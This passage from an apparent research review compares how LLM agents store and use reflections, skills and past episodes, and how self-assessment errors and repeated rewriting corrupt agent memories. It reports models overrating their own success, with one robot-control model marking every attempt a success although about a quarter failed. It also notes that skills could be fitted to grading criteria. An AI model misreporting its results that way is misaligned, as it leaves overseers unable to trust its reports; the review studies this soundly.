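| Screenshots only | 56.0% |
| A caption for each screenshot | 56.8% |
| Facts about the change after each action | 60.2% |

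A single attempt succeeded 49.8% of the time on average, so every method was better than choosing at random. The short summary, which most resembles a stored reflection, did worst, trailing the narrative by 5.2 points, or about 19 tasks. The other three methods differ by only a few tasks, which may be due to chance. The comparison with screenshots is a little unfair because the judge's context could fit only five from each attempt.

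The narrative is harder to get wrong because each fact is a small claim that can be checked against two adjacent images. Suppose the worker clicks slightly beside the Save button and records in its notes that it saved the file. A caption of the next screenshot may describe only an ordinary document, but a model that compares the images from before and after the click can detect that nothing changed. If the model misreads one image, the mistake affects one fact. The author of a short summary has to decide which of thirty actions mattered and how they were connected, so one misunderstanding can distort the whole account. The narrative also omits most explanations, which leaves fewer chances to name a false cause.

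Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues found support for this with a weaker model, Qwen3-VL-30B, which made ten attempts at each task and succeeded in 33.3% of them on average. With the same model as both narrator and judge, the success rate rose to 40.9%. Replacing only the narrator with GPT-5 raised it to 44.7%, and replacing only the judge raised it to 49.4%. The small model was evidently better at describing single steps than at deciding which attempt had succeeded.

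The researchers measured the judge's accuracy on the 159 tasks where some of ten GPT-5 attempts had succeeded and others had failed. The judge's choice satisfied OSWorld's script on 78.4% of these tasks. A random choice would have done so on about 62%, based on the agent's average success rate. The researchers then inspected the 35 tasks where the judge and the script disagreed, and concluded that the judge had been right on 23 of them, because the scripts often accept only one predefined solution. By this count, the judge was right 92.8% of the time. The researchers seem to have rechecked only the disagreements, which could raise the judge's score but not lower it, because they would have missed any failed attempt that the judge chose and the script wrongly accepted.

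Of the 12 remaining errors, eight came from false details in the narratives. In one task, the user wanted the colours of a photo to be more vivid. The agent set the vibrancy to −17.0, which makes colours duller, but the narrator missed the minus sign even with the enlarged view and wrote 17.0. The other four errors involved Agent S3's coding agent, which may finish a task in one step and so produce a very short narrative. In a task to hide spreadsheet rows containing "N/A", the judge preferred an unfinished attempt with many plausible clicks to one that had finished the task with a program.

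These accuracy figures are for choosing between attempts, which is easier than judging a single one. The researchers also adapted an existing judge, WebJudge, to score each GPT-5 Mini attempt on its own, from 1 to 5. Picking the highest-scoring attempt gave a success rate of 50.4%, barely above the average of 49.8%. An evaluator that writes memories normally reads only one attempt, so its task is closer to WebJudge's.

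The results also don't show that narratives would make better memories. A list of thirty facts records what happened, but a later worker also needs to know which steps to repeat. A model has to draw that lesson, and it can draw the wrong one even if every fact is correct. A later section covers experiments in which rewriting correct experience did harm.

### What an imperfect filter lets into memory

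Suppose a system stores an attempt only if the evaluator accepts it. Let $p$ be the agent's success rate, $t$ the share of true successes that the evaluator accepts, and $f$ the share of failures that it accepts. The share of stored entries that are true successes is then

$$\frac{p\,t}{p\,t + (1-p)\,f}$$

If an evaluator accepts 90% of successes and 20% of failures, the reliability of the agent's memory depends on how often the agent succeeds. If it succeeds in 40 of 100 attempts, the system stores 36 successes and 12 of the 60 failures, so 75% of the entries are true successes. If it succeeds in only 20, the system stores 18 successes and 16 of the 80 failures, and the share falls to about 53%. The evaluator has the same error rates in both cases, but the weaker agent produces more failures that can be accepted by mistake, so the agents that most need to learn from experience will tend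 to have the least reliable memories.

The formula is easier to interpret as odds:

$$\frac{\text{true successes stored}}{\text{failures stored}} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{t}{f}$$

Halving the share of failures accepted, from 20% to 10%, doubles these odds. For the agent with a 20% success rate, it raises the share of true successes among accepted attempts from 53% to 69%. Accepting every success instead of 90% would raise it only to 56%. A strict evaluator is therefore usually better for this purpose, even if it discards many good attempts. A failure stored as a success can mislead the agent repeatedly, while discarding a success loses one example that the agent may get another chance to replace.

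The next table applies the formula to the error rates that Rosset and colleagues measured on their second set of 106 web trajectories.

| Evaluator | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | True successes in memory if the agent succeeds 20% of the time | 40% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge with GPT-4o | 88% | 60% | 27% | 49% | 85% |
| WebVoyager's judge with GPT-5.2 | 82% | 28% | 42% | 66% | 92% |
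| Universal Verifier | 69% | 8% | 68% | 85% | 97% |

The original Agent S completed about 20% of OSWorld tasks with GPT-4o. At that rate, with the first evaluator in the table, nearly three quarters of the attempts stored as successes would have been failures. For an agent that succeeds 80% of the time, as the best now do on OSWorld, relatively few would be. This assumes that the evaluator's error rates stay the same, but a strong agent's failures may be harder to recognise.

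Splitting tasks into subtasks should also help. Suppose every task has five subtasks that must all succeed, and that these are independent and equally likely to succeed. A 20% success rate on whole tasks then implies about 72% on each subtask. With the evaluator that accepts 90% of successes and 20% of failures, 92% of the stored subtasks would be true successes, compared with 53% of stored whole tasks. Real subtasks are not independent, so this is only a rough estimate, but it supports storing experience in small pieces. The figure for Agent S is unknown because nobody has published error rates for its DONE rule, which lets the worker judge whether a subtask succeeded.

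The summary can be wrong even when the verdict is right. If 75% of the entries are true successes and a tenth of those have a seriously wrong summary, only about 68% of the entries are reliable. No audit has yet measured how often stored reflections on true successes have seriously wrong summaries. The eight narrative errors among the Behavior Judge's 159 choices don't provide that rate, because they include only false details that led to a wrong choice.

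Some evidence suggests that wrong verdicts also do harm in training, where a reward affects the model directly. Wang and colleagues trained a phone agent with four sources of reward. The agent succeeded on 54.6% of easy tasks when the reward came from a script that checked the phone's state, and on between 39.9% and 45.4% when it came from model judges. Two of the judges were equally accurate. The agent trained with the stricter one scored 2.7 points higher, but by the end of training the two agents were level on the full set of tasks.

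### A robot that believed it had succeeded

A direct test of mislabelled memories would store the same experiences with right and wrong verdicts and compare the results. The closest study is *From Language to Action* (Shaji, Huppertz and colleagues, 2026), in which a language model controls a simulated household robot through commands such as moving to a place or grabbing an object. At the end of each task, the model writes a report with its own verdict on whether it succeeded and a summary of what it did. The report goes into episodic memory, which the model can search later.

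The robot had to put a mug, a box and a cube on a shelf, and then swap the mug and the cube. The swap required a temporary place for one of them, because the robot could hold only one object at a time. The simulator recorded whether each attempt really succeeded.

| Model | Attempts at the swap | True success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 16 | 100% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 306 | 75.5% |
| Qwen3 Coder | 320 | 66.2% |
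| GPT-4.1 | 81 | 44.4% |

All the models that sometimes failed overestimated their success. DeepSeek V3.1 rated all 306 of its attempts as successes, and roughly 75 of those ratings were wrong. In the notation above, $t$ and $f$ were both 1, so its verdict filtered out nothing. If it retrieved three random reports on the swap, there would be about a 57% chance that at least one described a failure as a success.

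The robot's success rate rose slightly for GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3.1 as the memory grew to three earlier attempts. For Qwen3 Coder, it rose slightly on the first task and fell slightly on the second. Shaji and colleagues call the overall effect on success inconclusive and suspect that wrongly labelled memories caused Qwen's decline. This is plausible, but DeepSeek improved slightly even though it never reported a failure.

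One possible reason is that a report can contain useful facts even when its verdict is wrong. Several models took the instruction to put everything on the shelf literally and tried to pick up a large television, which the simulator did not allow. A note that the television cannot be moved would save time in later attempts, whether or not the robot had put the other objects in the right place. The memories generally reduced the number of commands the models used. The objects also started in the same positions every time, so a correct detail from one attempt stayed correct in the next.

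Shaji and colleagues propose having a person or a separate model check the agent's belief before a report enters the memory. They did not test this, so the study does not show how much harm the wrong labels do.

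## Comparisons of reflections with retries, raw records and no memory

A correct reflection can add nothing, because the agent might have succeeded on its next attempt without it. To measure how much reflections help, researchers have to compare the reflecting agent with one that gets everything except the reflections. Most of the trials described so far made this comparison only partially.

### Other reasons for a higher score

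An agent that reflects after a failure also gets another attempt. Language models choose their output partly at random, so a second attempt can succeed even if nothing else has changed. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If attempts were independent, an agent that succeeds 30% of the time would solve 66% of its tasks within three attempts, without any memory. Real attempts are not fully independent, since a model tends to repeat its mistakes.

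The agent may also receive feedback on whether its answers are correct. In Reflexion's HotpotQA experiment, a grader told the agent which answers were wrong, so it could not replace a right answer with a wrong one. Writing and reading reflections also takes tokens that could have been used for more attempts. Repeating the same task also helps the agent, as with the note about the desk lamp in ALFWorld.

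Each of these confounds has its own control:

| Confound | Control |
|---|---|
| Another attempt | Allow the same number of attempts with no text carried over |
| A correctness signal | Give the signal to both agents or to neither |
| Extra tokens | Let the other agent spend the same number on further attempts, or give it an unrelated note of the same length |
| The same task again | Test on tasks that played no part in writing the notes |

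*When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) sets out a protocol that covers much of this. It gives all methods the same model, tools, access to feedback, and limits on stored entries and updates, and it allows no memories from test tasks. However, it has no control condition with an unrelated note, so it can't rule out that an agent benefits from having any note in its prompt, regardless of content.

### Reflection against a plain retry

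In *VRL-Bench*, Bai, Miao and colleagues (2026) compared reflection with retrying without memory. They gave three small models up to six attempts at each task and stopped at the first success. The tasks came from WebShop and MiniWoB, a collection of short browser tasks. All methods shared the same first attempt, so any difference between them arose in later attempts, when the agent had something to reflect on.

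Besides Reflexion, they tested two later methods. Dynamic Cheatsheet keeps rewriting a single sheet of notes, and ACE adds entries to a playbook. Both normally carry notes from one task to another, but here they used only failures from the current case. The table shows the percentage solved within six attempts:

| Benchmark | Model | Plain retry | Reflexion | Dynamic Cheatsheet | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
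| MiniWoB | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.3 | 88.9 | 85.8 | 89.4 |
| MiniWoB | GPT-5.4 nano | 82.5 | 85.9 | 81.6 | 84.5 |
| MiniWoB | GLM-4.7-FlashX | 82.5 | 81.2 | 79.2 | 82.7 |
| WebShop | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 45.0 | 51.0 | 46.0 | 59.0 |
| WebShop | GPT-5.4 nano | 39.0 | 55.0 | 45.0 | 50.0 |
| WebShop | GLM-4.7-FlashX | 50.0 | 46.0 | 39.0 | 45.0 |

Reflexion did better than plain retrying with two of the models and worse with the third. Its largest gain was 16 points (95% confidence interval 8 to 25), on WebShop with GPT-5.4 nano. Shinn and colleagues abandoned WebShop in 2023 because their agent's reflections helped so little. Newer models can evidently learn more from failed attempts at its shopping tasks.

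A reflection can also make the agent stick too closely to its first diagnosis of a failure. On one WebShop task, the agent with reflections did this and failed all six attempts, while the agent without them tried a different product and succeeded on its second attempt.

Bai and colleagues hid the stored reflections from the agent before some attempts. They used GPT-4o mini on 134 ALFWorld tasks, with up to six attempts each. The agent solved 76.1% of the tasks when it always saw its reflections, 74.6% when it never did, and 81.3% when they were hidden a quarter of the time. On 100 HotpotQA questions, with up to five attempts each, it answered 49% correctly with reflections and 50% without. The differences between these final scores could be due to chance. Even so, the gain from reflections on ALFWorld is far below the 22 points that Shinn and colleagues reported with an older model and twelve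 attempts.

On ALFWorld, the agent solved 15 tasks only with reflections and 13 only without them. Two identical runs would also solve somewhat different tasks, but the pattern is consistent with reflections directing the agent towards some solutions and away from others.

To keep alternatives open, Bai and colleagues' own method, VEX², has a model list several possible plans after a failure and divide the remaining attempts among them. For example, after an agent failed to buy the right make-up foundation, the model assigned three of the five remaining attempts to a different product, two to checking the current product's options again, and none to repeating the purchase. VEX² beat plain retrying in all six settings, by 1.6 to 17 points, although two of the gains could be due to chance. All of these comparisons match the number of attempts but not the number of tokens, which favours methods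 that write extra text.

*DecompGym* (2026) makes a similar comparison with more recent models, and the benefit of reflection again depends heavily on the model. Its agents design algorithms that split a large optimisation problem into smaller ones. When allowed two or three attempts, they succeeded in 27 more of the paired cases by reflecting than by generating a new answer. Claude Sonnet 5 accounted for 17 of the 27, while GPT-6 Luna did slightly worse with reflection.

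### Reflection without a correctness signal

In these experiments the agent received a signal when it had succeeded. Li and Tao (2026), in *When Does Memory Help Multi-Trajectory Inference for Tool-Use LLM Agents?*, removed that signal. Their agent always used its full budget, and a grader checked the answers only afterwards. A reward model, which is a language model that scores each step, triggered a reflection whenever an attempt scored below 0.3 out of 1.

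The simplest version made five attempts in a row, and a task counted as solved if any attempt was right. Another used Monte Carlo tree search, in which the agent proposes several next steps at each point and spends more effort on the branches the reward model scores highly. Li and Tao compared reflections with facts extracted from earlier attempts, such as the names of the tables in a database. They also tested raw records, which show the agent the other steps it just tried from the same point and the result of each.

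In WikiSQL and WikiTQ, the agent queries a database, and in KGQA it follows links in a large collection of facts. Terminal-Bench tasks require commands that change the computer, so the agent cannot go back and explore another branch.

| Method | WikiSQL, 51 questions | WikiTQ, 49 | KGQA, 69 | Terminal-Bench, 89 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 39.2% | 28.6% | 13.0% | 7.9% |
| Five attempts, no memory | 49.0% | 40.8% | 31.9% | 23.6% |
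| Five attempts, facts | 47.1% | 34.7% | 31.9% | 25.8% |
| Five attempts, reflections | 58.8% | 49.0% | 33.3% | 25.8% |
| Five attempts, reflections and facts | 52.9% | 46.9% | | |
| Tree search, no memory | 49.0% | 38.8% | 23.2% | |
| Tree search, raw records | 47.1% | 36.7% | 34.8% | |
| Tree search, reflections | 60.8% | 44.9% | 34.8% | |

In the Terminal-Bench column, four more attempts alone raised the score by 15.7 points, and adding reflections raised it by another 2.2. If a study had compared one attempt with five reflective ones, reflection would have appeared to add nearly 18 points.

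Reflection raised the score in every comparison, but the gain was statistically significant only under tree search, on WikiSQL and KGQA. Li and Tao suggest that the reward model rejects steps based on bad reflections before they can make an attempt fail. For one WikiSQL question, the agent had to find the platform of a game by 3G Studios. The answer was in the table "SWAT Games", but the agent kept looking in tables with more obvious names. In its reflection, it correctly wrote that it needed a table with columns for platform, year and developer, but in five ordinary attempts it still never opened the right one. Under tree search, one of the steps proposed after the reflection opened that table, and the reward model gave the branch a high score.

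If this explanation is right, reflection should turn fewer right answers into wrong ones under tree search. It did on WikiSQL (none versus two) and KGQA (two versus four), but not on WikiTQ (two versus one). The evidence that reflection needs tree search is also limited. Tree search with reflections was not significantly better than five attempts with reflections on any benchmark, and the two significant results would not remain significant after a standard correction for the study's 23 comparisons.

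On three of the four benchmarks, Claude Haiku 3.5 performed the tasks while the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the reflections, so some of the benefit may have come from a stronger model's advice. On KGQA, where Sonnet did both, reflections added only one correct answer over five attempts.

The KGQA results also give reason for caution about crediting the content of the reflections. Under tree search, raw records and reflections each helped the agent answer ten questions it had otherwise failed, and nine of those questions were the same. Any reminder of what the agent had already tried may have been enough. On WikiSQL, however, reflections did 13.7 points better than raw records, so their diagnosis of earlier failures may have mattered there.

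Extracted facts did not improve accuracy, but they shortened attempts by 19% to 26% on the database and KGQA questions. An agent that remembers the table names doesn't need to list the tables again. It skipped that step in 77% of later attempts on WikiSQL and 70% on WikiTQ.

Combining facts with reflections reduced the benefit of each. Success fell from 58.8% with reflections alone to 52.9% with both on WikiSQL, and from 49.0% to 46.9% on WikiTQ. The agent skipped the listing step in only 20% and 23% of later attempts, respectively. According to Li and Tao, the reflection usually contained an explicit plan that began with finding the right table. The agent followed this plan and ignored the facts that made the plan's first step unnecessary.

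This explains the lost time better than the lost accuracy, which is only three questions on WikiSQL and one on WikiTQ. In one comparison, the paper's appendix also gives lower totals for reflections alone, 27 and 23 correct answers, the same as for the combination. There is good evidence for the conflict between plans and facts, but not for the drop in success.

### Skills written from the agent's own run

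Many current agents store lessons as skills, which are files of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that the agent can open when needed. *EvoClawBench* (Peng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents benefit from skills they write themselves. Most of its 100 office, coding and data tasks consist of five to ten similar parts.

Each model worked in three ways. It solved the task directly, wrote a skill beforehand and then solved the task with it, or solved the task once, wrote a skill from that run and then solved the same task again in a fresh workspace. Peng and colleagues used two runtimes, OpenClaw and nanobot, which are the programs that connect a model to its files and tools. The scores below also include one simple test task:

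| Model | Runtime | Direct | Skill written beforehand (skills created) | Skill from own run (skills created) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | nanobot | 96.1% | 96.7% (101) | 96.2% (100) |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenClaw | 18.6% | 18.1% (22) | 1.1% (0) |
| GPT-5.4 mini | nanobot | 88.7% | 87.4% (100) | 89.8% (82) |
| GPT-5.4 mini | OpenClaw | 19.1% | 19.4% (22) | 19.4% (20) |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | nanobot | 91.0% | 92.9% (99) | 94.5% (99) |
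| MiniMax-M2.7 | OpenClaw | 18.9% | 17.0% (26) | 19.1% (20) |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | nanobot | 56.5% | 59.9% (70) | 54.3% (39) |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | OpenClaw | 19.2% | 17.4% (21) | 19.1% (22) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | nanobot | 77.8% | 4.8% (27) | 1.0% (0) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | OpenClaw | 20.0% | 15.1% (21) | 0.0% (0) |

The most striking results are the large declines, such as DeepSeek's fall from 77.8% to 1.0% in nanobot. Peng and colleagues attribute most declines to the quality and fit of the skills. But in the three worst cases, the model created no skills from its own runs, so it had no bad advice to follow. The last run was therefore another attempt without a skill, and DeepSeek should have scored near 78% again. Its exact score, 0.99%, is what one perfect result in 101 tasks would give.

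The authoring step probably failed, and the same fault, or its consequences, also stopped the final run. DeepSeek's 4.8% with skills written beforehand seems to be a similar case, since it created only 27 skills for 101 tasks. These failures matter to anyone who wants to use such a system, but they are not evidence that reflections are misleading.

OpenClaw's other results are hard to interpret too. All five models scored between 18% and 20% when they worked directly, including GPT-5.4, which scored 96% in nanobot. Scores this similar suggest that something in the setup prevented most tasks from succeeding, whatever the model did.

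In the seven cases where the models did create skills from their own runs, the effect ranged from a loss of 2.1 points to a gain of 3.5, averaging a gain of 0.4. Peng and colleagues ran each condition only once, so differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

The design favours the own-run skills because the model sees the grading criteria and the details of its first grade before it writes the skill, and then repeats the same task with the same files. A skill could therefore record how to satisfy the grading criteria rather than a generally useful method. Even so, the average gain was close to zero.

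The full skill procedures, including the authoring step and any first run, also used about 2.5 to 4.8 times as many tokens as solving the task directly. Three or four direct attempts would have used about the same number of tokens, but the main comparison did not include them.

A small test on four tasks, also with a single run each, did include a kind of placebo:

| Condition | Score |
|---|---|
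| Direct | 54.2% |
| Instructions for using skills, but an empty skill | 74.1% |
| Irrelevant skill | 55.8% |
| Skill written beforehand | 58.3% |
| Skill from own run | 55.7% |

The empty skill did far better than any real one. Random variation may explain much of this, but the instructions also differed. Agents working directly were told to solve each part from scratch, while agents with skills were told to check their outputs before finishing. That reminder could help an agent even if it never read the skill.

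### Skills written before any attempt

Readers often take the first version of *SkillsBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) as evidence that agents cannot write their own lessons. On 84 professional tasks, skills prepared by people raised the average success rate by 16.2 percentage points, while skills the agents wrote themselves lowered it by 1.3 points.

But the agents wrote these skills before they attempted the task, so they had no failed commands or unexpected results to learn from. An agent that did not know about a quirk in a file format, for example, could hardly warn itself about it. The experiment was meant to isolate what a model already knew, so it provides little evidence about reflection on experience.

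The human-written skills show that the right words can help. Agents could find, understand and use them to complete more tasks. In the current version, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) report a similar result, with human-written skills raising average success from 33.9% to 50.5% across 18 combinations of model and agent software on 87 tasks. Length alone does not seem to explain the gain. The five tasks with the longest documentation gained only 0.7 points, while tasks with the two shorter classes of documentation gained about 20.

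In the new version, one model session wrote the skill without solving the task, and another session used it. Self-written skills did worse under this setup, lowering success by 8.1 to 11.5 points. Li and colleagues examined twelve of the trajectories and found several causes. In two of the three systems, most trajectories showed no sign that the agent had noticed the skill. In another case, the model spent so long on the skill that it never produced the required output, although it had already made a correct version in a temporary folder.

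Some skills contained confident mistakes. In one, the model wrote that the measurements in a 3D scan were in millimetres and had to be converted. The agent followed this instruction, and its answer for the object's mass was wrong by a factor of a thousand. This example is debatable, because the benchmark's maintainers later changed the test to accept the millimetre reading. The clearest success was also misleading, because the model had looked around the workspace and its "skill" was largely a list of the exact parts of an app that needed fixing.

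### Lessons from experience on new tasks

A fairer test of reflection gives the agent experience on some tasks and measures its performance on others. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption*, ran such a test on household tasks, spreadsheets, programming, web search and the use of software functions. Six models attempted half of the tasks in each area. A model then read the successful and failed trajectories, extracted patterns from each and merged them into one skill. The model that had attempted the first half of the tasks used this skill on the other half.

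Each of the six models received skills from five different writers in five areas, which makes 150 combinations. Success rose in 75% of them and fell in 25%. Averaged over all combinations, the gain was about 2.3 percentage points:

| Area | Average change in points | Share of combinations that got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets | +3.6 | 13% |
| Use of software functions | +2.9 | |
| Web search | +2.3 | |
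| Programming | +2.1 | 13% |
| Household tasks (ALFWorld) | +0.5 | 47% |

In 25 of the combinations, the same model gathered the experience, wrote the skill and used it, the closest case to an agent reflecting on its own work. These combinations gained about 2.4 points on average. Nineteen improved, five got worse and one stayed the same.

This is better evidence for written lessons than *EvoClawBench* provides, because the test tasks were new, every evaluation ran three times, and the agent could not retry failed tasks. However, the gain is small and far below the 16 points from human-written skills, although the two benchmarks contain different tasks. The agent without a skill also had a shorter prompt, so the extra text itself may have affected the overall average.

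A further test suggests that the content of a skill matters. Huang and colleagues rewrote the same skills as numbered lists, bullet points, checklists and ordinary prose, and found no significant difference between the formats. Using a skill by a different writer did make a significant difference for five of the six models. On spreadsheets, GPT-5.4 solved the most tasks without help but wrote the least useful skills, while the small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote the most useful ones.

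### Lessons against the full history

An agent could also keep its past work in the prompt instead of writing lessons about it. *ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared these options on sequences of 100 related tasks, ordered roughly from easy to hard. In one condition, the agent started each task afresh. In another, it kept its earlier work and the evaluator's feedback in context. In the third, it kept both and could also write and revise skills after each task.

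The comparison covered GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.7 in law, finance and healthcare. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score was 0.469 without history, 0.585 with it, and 0.582 with both history and skills. Nearly all the improvement therefore came from the history and feedback. On healthcare questions with one exact answer, GPT-5.3-Codex rose from 0.321 to 0.857 whether or not it wrote skills. A gain this large may come partly from the model learning what form of answer the evaluator expected.

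The agent with skills still had the history, so the experiment tests whether skills add anything to it, not whether they can replace it. An agent that has worked for months could not fit its whole history into its prompt and would have to choose between summaries and a small selection of old records. A later section compares raw episodes with lessons that a model keeps rewriting. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) proposes a broader test that compares agents with no skill, a hand-picked skill or a library of skills, each with and without memory from earlier work.

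### When written lessons beat the alternatives

A written reflection is most likely to beat a plain retry when the agent would otherwise repeat itself. In the ALFWorld experiment by Bai and colleagues, some versions sometimes hid the reflections from the agent. In those versions, the agent exactly repeated an earlier failed sequence of actions in an estimated 37.6% of attempts when it could not see the reflections, and in 10.9% when it could. Exact repeats never succeeded, while about one in five changed attempts did. An instruction to try something different might achieve part of this with fewer resources, but the main comparison did not test this. If retries already vary a lot and use few resources, a fixed diagnosis is more likely to hinder the agent.

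Lessons also help more when they contain something the model doesn't already know. In *SkillsBench*, human-written skills added 28.8 points in natural science but only 9.7 in mathematics and 11.6 in software engineering, where models have seen far more examples in training. An agent can learn such things from its own attempts, for example when they reveal a local rule or an unusual file format, but it has nothing of this kind to record before the first attempt.

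Skills should be based on experience that includes some successes. When Huang and colleagues varied the mix of successes and failures, skills based only on failures consistently did worst. The best mix depended on the task. Failures were unusually useful in ALFWorld, where they show which actions the environment does not allow.

Specific lessons work better than sensible general advice. One useful spreadsheet skill contained the instruction to store finished values in a file, because some programs do not calculate formulas written into it. A less useful skill contained the instruction to "resolve the contract before coding". General advice can look just as good. When GPT-5.4 chose the more useful of two skills from their text alone, it was right 46.4% of the time, slightly below chance. When the true difference was at least five points, it was right only 15.8% of the time.

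An evaluator that approves lessons because they read well could therefore fill a memory with the wrong ones. After Huang and colleagues told the judge to look for concrete causes of failure, specific actions and warnings about risky steps, it was right 73.8% of the time. That figure is probably too high, because they had derived these criteria from pairs of the same kind. But when they gave the criteria to the writers, new skills improved in all nine tests, by an average of 1.55 points. A safer check is to run the agent with and without a lesson before storing it. *Agent Skill Evaluation and Evolution* (Ding, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes another benchmark, SkillLearnBench, in which outside feedback was essential for improving skills because it kept errors from accumulating.

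Compared with the full history, written lessons are most useful for fixed procedures and exact outputs. In *ContinualSkillBench*, adding skills to the history improved scores on exact-answer questions in five of six comparisons and left the sixth unchanged. On open-ended questions, the history alone did better in five of six. A skill that helps an agent produce the required file format every time may also lead it to reuse an old solution when a question needs a new one.

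Finally, the agent has to reuse the lesson often enough to pay for it. If writing a lesson costs $A$, and a task costs $c_0$ without it and $c_1$ with it, the lesson saves resources only after

$$n > \frac{A}{c_0-c_1}$$

uses, and only if $c_1$ is smaller than $c_0$. On twelve *EvoClawBench* tasks, Peng and colleagues found that skills written from the agent's own runs would start to save time after nine uses. They would never save tokens, because the agent used at least as many with the skill as without it. A lesson like that is worth keeping only if it raises the success rate, and on those twelve tasks it slightly lowered it.

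## Experiments on memories that grow over many episodes

An agent that writes a lesson after every task soon has more lessons than it can use, and many of them overlap. To deal with this, designers often have a model consolidate many past episodes into a shorter set of general lessons. Some systems, such as Dynamic Cheatsheet and ACE, repeat this after every task, on the assumption that another update won't make the lessons worse.

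In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang and colleagues tested this assumption over hundreds of episodes. In their key experiments, the episodes were successful or came with correct solutions, so false success labels could not explain a bad result. The memories usually helped at first but became less useful as the model kept rewriting them, and sometimes ended up worse than no memory.

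### The same episodes on three schedules

The researchers had a model consolidate the same episodes in three ways. In the first, it consolidated the whole pool in a single pass. In the second, it consolidated each type of task separately, and the researchers joined the results. In the third, it received the episodes in small batches and updated its memory after each one. A working agent has to use something like the third method because its episodes arrive over time.

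On ALFWorld, the streamed memory scored 17 to 38 percentage points lower than the memory from a single pass. Consolidating each type of task separately worked better than consolidating all types together, and streamed batches of one type did less harm than mixed batches. By contrast, when training changes a model's parameters, mixing old and new tasks usually protects against forgetting.

More experience could also make the memory worse. On WebShop, Zhang and colleagues used Agent Workflow Memory, which turns successful trajectories into reusable workflows. The agent's success rate on 50 test tasks was 0.64 with a memory built from 8 examples, but 0.20 with one built from 128, the same as with no memory. On ScienceWorld, where each update covered four episodes, scores peaked after about 20 updates and then declined until the experiment ended at 100.

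A good starting memory did not help for long. In another ALFWorld experiment, GPT-5.4 wrote ten general lessons from 768 episodes. With these lessons, the model Qwen3.5-27B completed 41 of 48 test tasks, compared with 19 without them. GPT-5-nano then rewrote the memory 200 times, each time with six new episodes, and Qwen's score fell to 22. In a separate run with a similar setup, GPT-5-nano merged 50 entries into one long procedure in a single update, after which Qwen completed 13 fewer tasks. GPT-5-nano is much weaker than GPT-5.4, so using it as the editor may explain part of the damage. But GPT-5.4 also damaged memories when it did the updating.

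### Problems GPT-5.4 had already solved

The most striking result involves 19 problems from ARC-AGI Stream, all of which GPT-5.4 had solved without memory. Zhang and colleagues streamed these problems through the memory one at a time, with the correct solutions attached, and then tested GPT-5.4 on the same problems again. By the tenth round it solved only 10 of the 19, or about 53%. With a memory built from all 19 at once, it solved 18. (In the paper's abstract, 54% appears as the share of problems that GPT-5.4 failed, but in the results it is roughly the share that it still solved.)

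The researchers later repeated the experiment ten times. GPT-5.4 averaged 55.8% with the streamed memory and 70.0% with the memory built in one pass. The difference is too large to be due to chance, but it is only a third as large as in the original run.

They also tested a larger set of 33 problems, each of which GPT-5.4 had solved in at least half of ten attempts without memory:

| Memory | Average accuracy | Problems solved at least once in ten runs |
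|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 33 |
| After one pass through the stream | 55.1% | 22 |
| After ten passes | 38.5% | 20 |

This table suggests that the original starting point of 100% was too high. If the 19 problems are among these 33 and GPT-5.4 could solve them every time, the average without memory would be at least 79%. More likely, the researchers picked problems that GPT-5.4 happened to solve in one run, and some of the later failures would have occurred without memory. The fall from 58.5% to 38.5% is a better estimate of the harm.

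The first pass hardly changed the average, but it changed which problems GPT-5.4 could solve. The model never solved 11 of the 33 problems, so it must have solved the other 22 about 83% of the time. The memory seems to have made GPT-5.4 more consistent, both in solving some problems and in failing others.

### Raw episodes as a control

If the rewriting does the damage, an agent that simply keeps its past episodes should do better. Zhang and colleagues tested this by putting the episodes into the prompt as examples, with no general lessons. The table shows the success rates on ALFWorld, averaged over four repeats:

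| Model | No memory | All episodes | ACE | Agent Workflow Memory | Dynamic Cheatsheet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 51.6% | 91.1% | 75.3% | 69.1% | 57.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 50.5% | 81.9% | 60.4% | 46.4% | 48.2% |

The other methods had no information beyond the episodes, and both models used the episodes better in their original form. On WebShop, too, the best version of this control beat Agent Workflow Memory with all three models tested.

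On AppWorld the results were mixed. ACE beat the episodes with two of the four models, by three or four tasks out of 100, and in one of these cases it also had correct outcome labels. So consolidation is not always worse, but a method that takes extra work should at least beat the material it started from, and these methods usually did not.

A model had already condensed the "raw" trajectories in the control, because they were too long for the prompt. In ALFWorld, for example, GPT-5.4 turned each trajectory into a short description, a tidied list of actions and some advice. The model wrote each of these texts from one episode and never revised it. The experiment therefore mainly compares summarising an episode once with rewriting a shared memory many times, which makes it more relevant to Agent S than a comparison with unprocessed trajectories would be.

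Zhang and colleagues also tested whether long prompts could explain the loss in accuracy by confusing the model. They filled the prompt with up to 3,200 unrelated problems, nearly 800,000 tokens. Accuracy fell by less than four points compared with a prompt an eighth as long, far less than the loss from consolidation.

### Frontier agents that manage their own memory

A capable agent might avoid the problem if it could organise its memory as it liked. Zhang and colleagues gave four models full control over their memory files through OpenCode, a general-purpose coding agent, with the reasoning effort set to the maximum. The models could read, revise or delete anything. The table gives their accuracy on 50 problems from ARC-AGI Stream:

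| Model | No memory | Best point | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

All four models' scores peaked within the first 128 steps and then declined. Some decline is expected, because the best of several noisy scores is usually higher than the last one even if the memory has not become worse. This could partly explain the drops for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, which were six and five problems respectively. The other two models each dropped by eleven problems, which is harder to explain by chance.

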